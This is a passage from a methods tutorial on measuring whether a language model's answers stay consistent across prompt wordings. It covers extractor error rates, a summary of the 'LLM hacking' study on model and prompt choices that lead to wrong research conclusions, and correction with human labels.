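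For misread answers, the tester can calculate how much the extractor's error rates would have to differ between wordings to produce the recorded gap if the model were consistent. If specificity is equal under both wordings, the formula for the false gap reduces to the common true "yes" rate p times the difference in sensitivity. A recorded gap D therefore needs

difference in sensitivity = D / p

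If sensitivity is equal instead, the required difference in specificity is D / (1 − p). If sensitivity rises and specificity falls by the same amount, each has to change by only D. For the school question, with p = 0.70, the required differences in points are:

| Recorded gap | Sensitivity alone | Specificity alone | Both, in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 each |
| 5.6 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 5.6 each |
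| 10.0 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 10.0 each |

The tester then has to judge whether such a difference is plausible. An 8-point difference in sensitivity is plausible, because a larger share of plain answers alone produced one in the earlier example. A rise of 14.3 points is impossible if sensitivity under wording A is already 0.90, because sensitivity can't exceed 1.

A small validation set makes this judgement less subjective. Suppose the set has 100 true "yes" and 100 true "no" answers per wording, and the extractor's sensitivity is 0.90 under A and 0.92 under B, with a specificity of 0.95 under both. The estimated false gap is 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.4 to +7.2. Extraction errors could plausibly explain a recorded gap of 5.6 points, but not one of 10. This comparison leaves out the sampling noise in the recorded gap, which the corrected test described earlier includes.

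The same reasoning applies to a result that shows no difference. The tester can calculate how much higher sensitivity would have to be under B to hide a real fall of a given size, which was 8 points in the earlier example of a hidden change.

### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a very large analysis of this kind in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong scientific conclusions caused by the choice of model, prompt or other settings, whether or not the researcher intended to mislead.

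Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets. They wrote 199 prompts, five to seven per task, which gave each task at least 90 combinations of model and prompt and produced 13 million labels overall. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The groups correspond to wordings in a consistency test. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels for the same texts.

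The table gives the results for four models and for labels assigned at random:

| Annotator | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% | 77.1% |
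| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% | – |

The false-positive rate is calculated from hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the rates of missed and reversed effects are calculated from the rest. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates. The last column covers only effects that the model detected in the right direction, and even then only 2.7 percent of GPT-4o's estimates were within 10 percent of the size found with human labels.

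The false-positive rates suggest that the errors often depended on the group. Errors unrelated to the group would leave the rate near 5 percent. Random labels came close to that, but GPT-4o's rate was 26.3 percent. Some of the excess comes from borderline cases, where a few changed labels can move a p-value across 0.05. When the p-value from human labels was just above that threshold, the false-positive rate approached 70 percent.

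These rates probably overstate the risk for a consistency test. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a keyword with texts that did not, and those two groups may differ more than one model's answers to two wordings of the same question. Newer models probably also make fewer labelling errors than GPT-4o. But high accuracy did not guarantee a low risk, since on one task some set-ups with an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 93 percent still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

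Baumann and colleagues also calculated how often at least one set-up would lead to each kind of wrong conclusion. By choosing the set-up, a researcher could have found an effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had none, hidden 98.1 percent of the real effects and reversed 68.3 percent of them. With only the seven best models, a false effect was still possible in 69.7 percent of cases. Such results are likely with many set-ups, because 90 independent tests with a false-positive rate of 5 percent would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. The first two figures are therefore better evidence of the danger of choosing a set-up after seeing the results than of the quality of a typical set-up.

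Human labels solved part of the problem. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10 percent. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30 and 38 percent. Two methods that use the human labels to correct the model's errors brought it close to 5 percent, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than combining the labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20 percent, which was lower than the average for either correction method.

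That last comparison favours human labels, because the labelled sample could make up as much as 70 percent of a dataset, and the benchmark was the result calculated from human labels for all the texts. With 4,000 stored answers, 1,000 labels would cover only a quarter of them, so a correction that uses an accurate extractor could improve the estimate more.

### What agreement between rules can't show

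Different extraction rules can give the same result because they make the same mistake. In the earlier example of plain and roundabout answers, four parsers that all missed the same share of the roundabout ones would produce the same false gap of about 5.6 points. Adding a grader helps only if it handles roundabout answers better than the parsers do.

The result that most rules support also depends on which rules the tester includes. An extractor that records "yes" for everything always gives a gap of zero, and adding several versions of it would create a majority for consistency. The tester should leave out rules with known faults, count near-copies as one rule, and give little weight to a non-significant result from an extractor with a low J.

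A rule can suit only part of the data. Yorke's coding description, for example, was accurate for 253 of the 500 prompts, but the other 247 were about mathematics. Its excess over the repeats was 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts and 2.2 on the coding prompts, where the 95 percent interval included zero. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the description came from applying it to the mathematics prompts, where it was wrong.

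The range of results across rules is not a confidence interval, because it has no known rate of capturing the true value. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples, if its assumptions hold. The four parsers above would all give a gap of about 5.6 points, although the true gap is zero. Each result also has sampling noise, so the tester should report a confidence interval for every rule.

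A tester who chooses the rules after seeing the results can support either conclusion. In the example with conditional answers, reporting only the second rule would make the model look perfectly consistent, and reporting only the fourth would give a highly significant gap. A full multiverse analysis reduces this freedom but does not remove it. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses to explore the impact* (2025) warns that researchers can still add or leave out analyses selectively, and recommends having a group of people propose the choices.

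For a smaller study, the tester can publish the list of rules before collecting the answers and mark any later additions. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering all set-ups in advance and reporting the results of each. Hasan and Lwowski found that the fallback rule alone could change a score by 22 points. They recommend reporting the share of unreadable answers and the scores under at least two rules.

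### When human labels should decide

If the tester has human labels for a random sample of the answers to each wording, the result corrected with those labels should take precedence over a vote among extraction rules, because the labels are evidence of the true categories and the vote only measures how often the rules agree. If nine of ten rules give a gap of about 6 points, but the corrected estimate is 0.5 points with a 95 percent interval from −2 to +3, the nine rules probably share an error.

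A correction based on few labels may not show whether there is a gap. In the school example, with 200 labels per wording, the PPI++ interval extends about 5 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.5 points would then be compatible with both no gap and a gap of 5 points, and the tester should not choose between them by accepting the result that most extraction rules give. The tester needs more labels, and can use disagreements between the rules to decide which answers to label first, provided that the analysis weights the labelled answers to represent all the answers.

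Reruns can also test the correction. If the tester uses the same human labels to correct each extractor's result, all the corrected gaps estimate the same true gap and should differ only by chance. Large differences suggest that the validation set is too small or does not represent the answers to one of the wordings.

Human labels can't settle choices about definitions, such as how to count a conditional "yes". If two rubrics are equally reasonable, the tester should have the readers record conditional answers separately, then report the corrected result under both rubrics.
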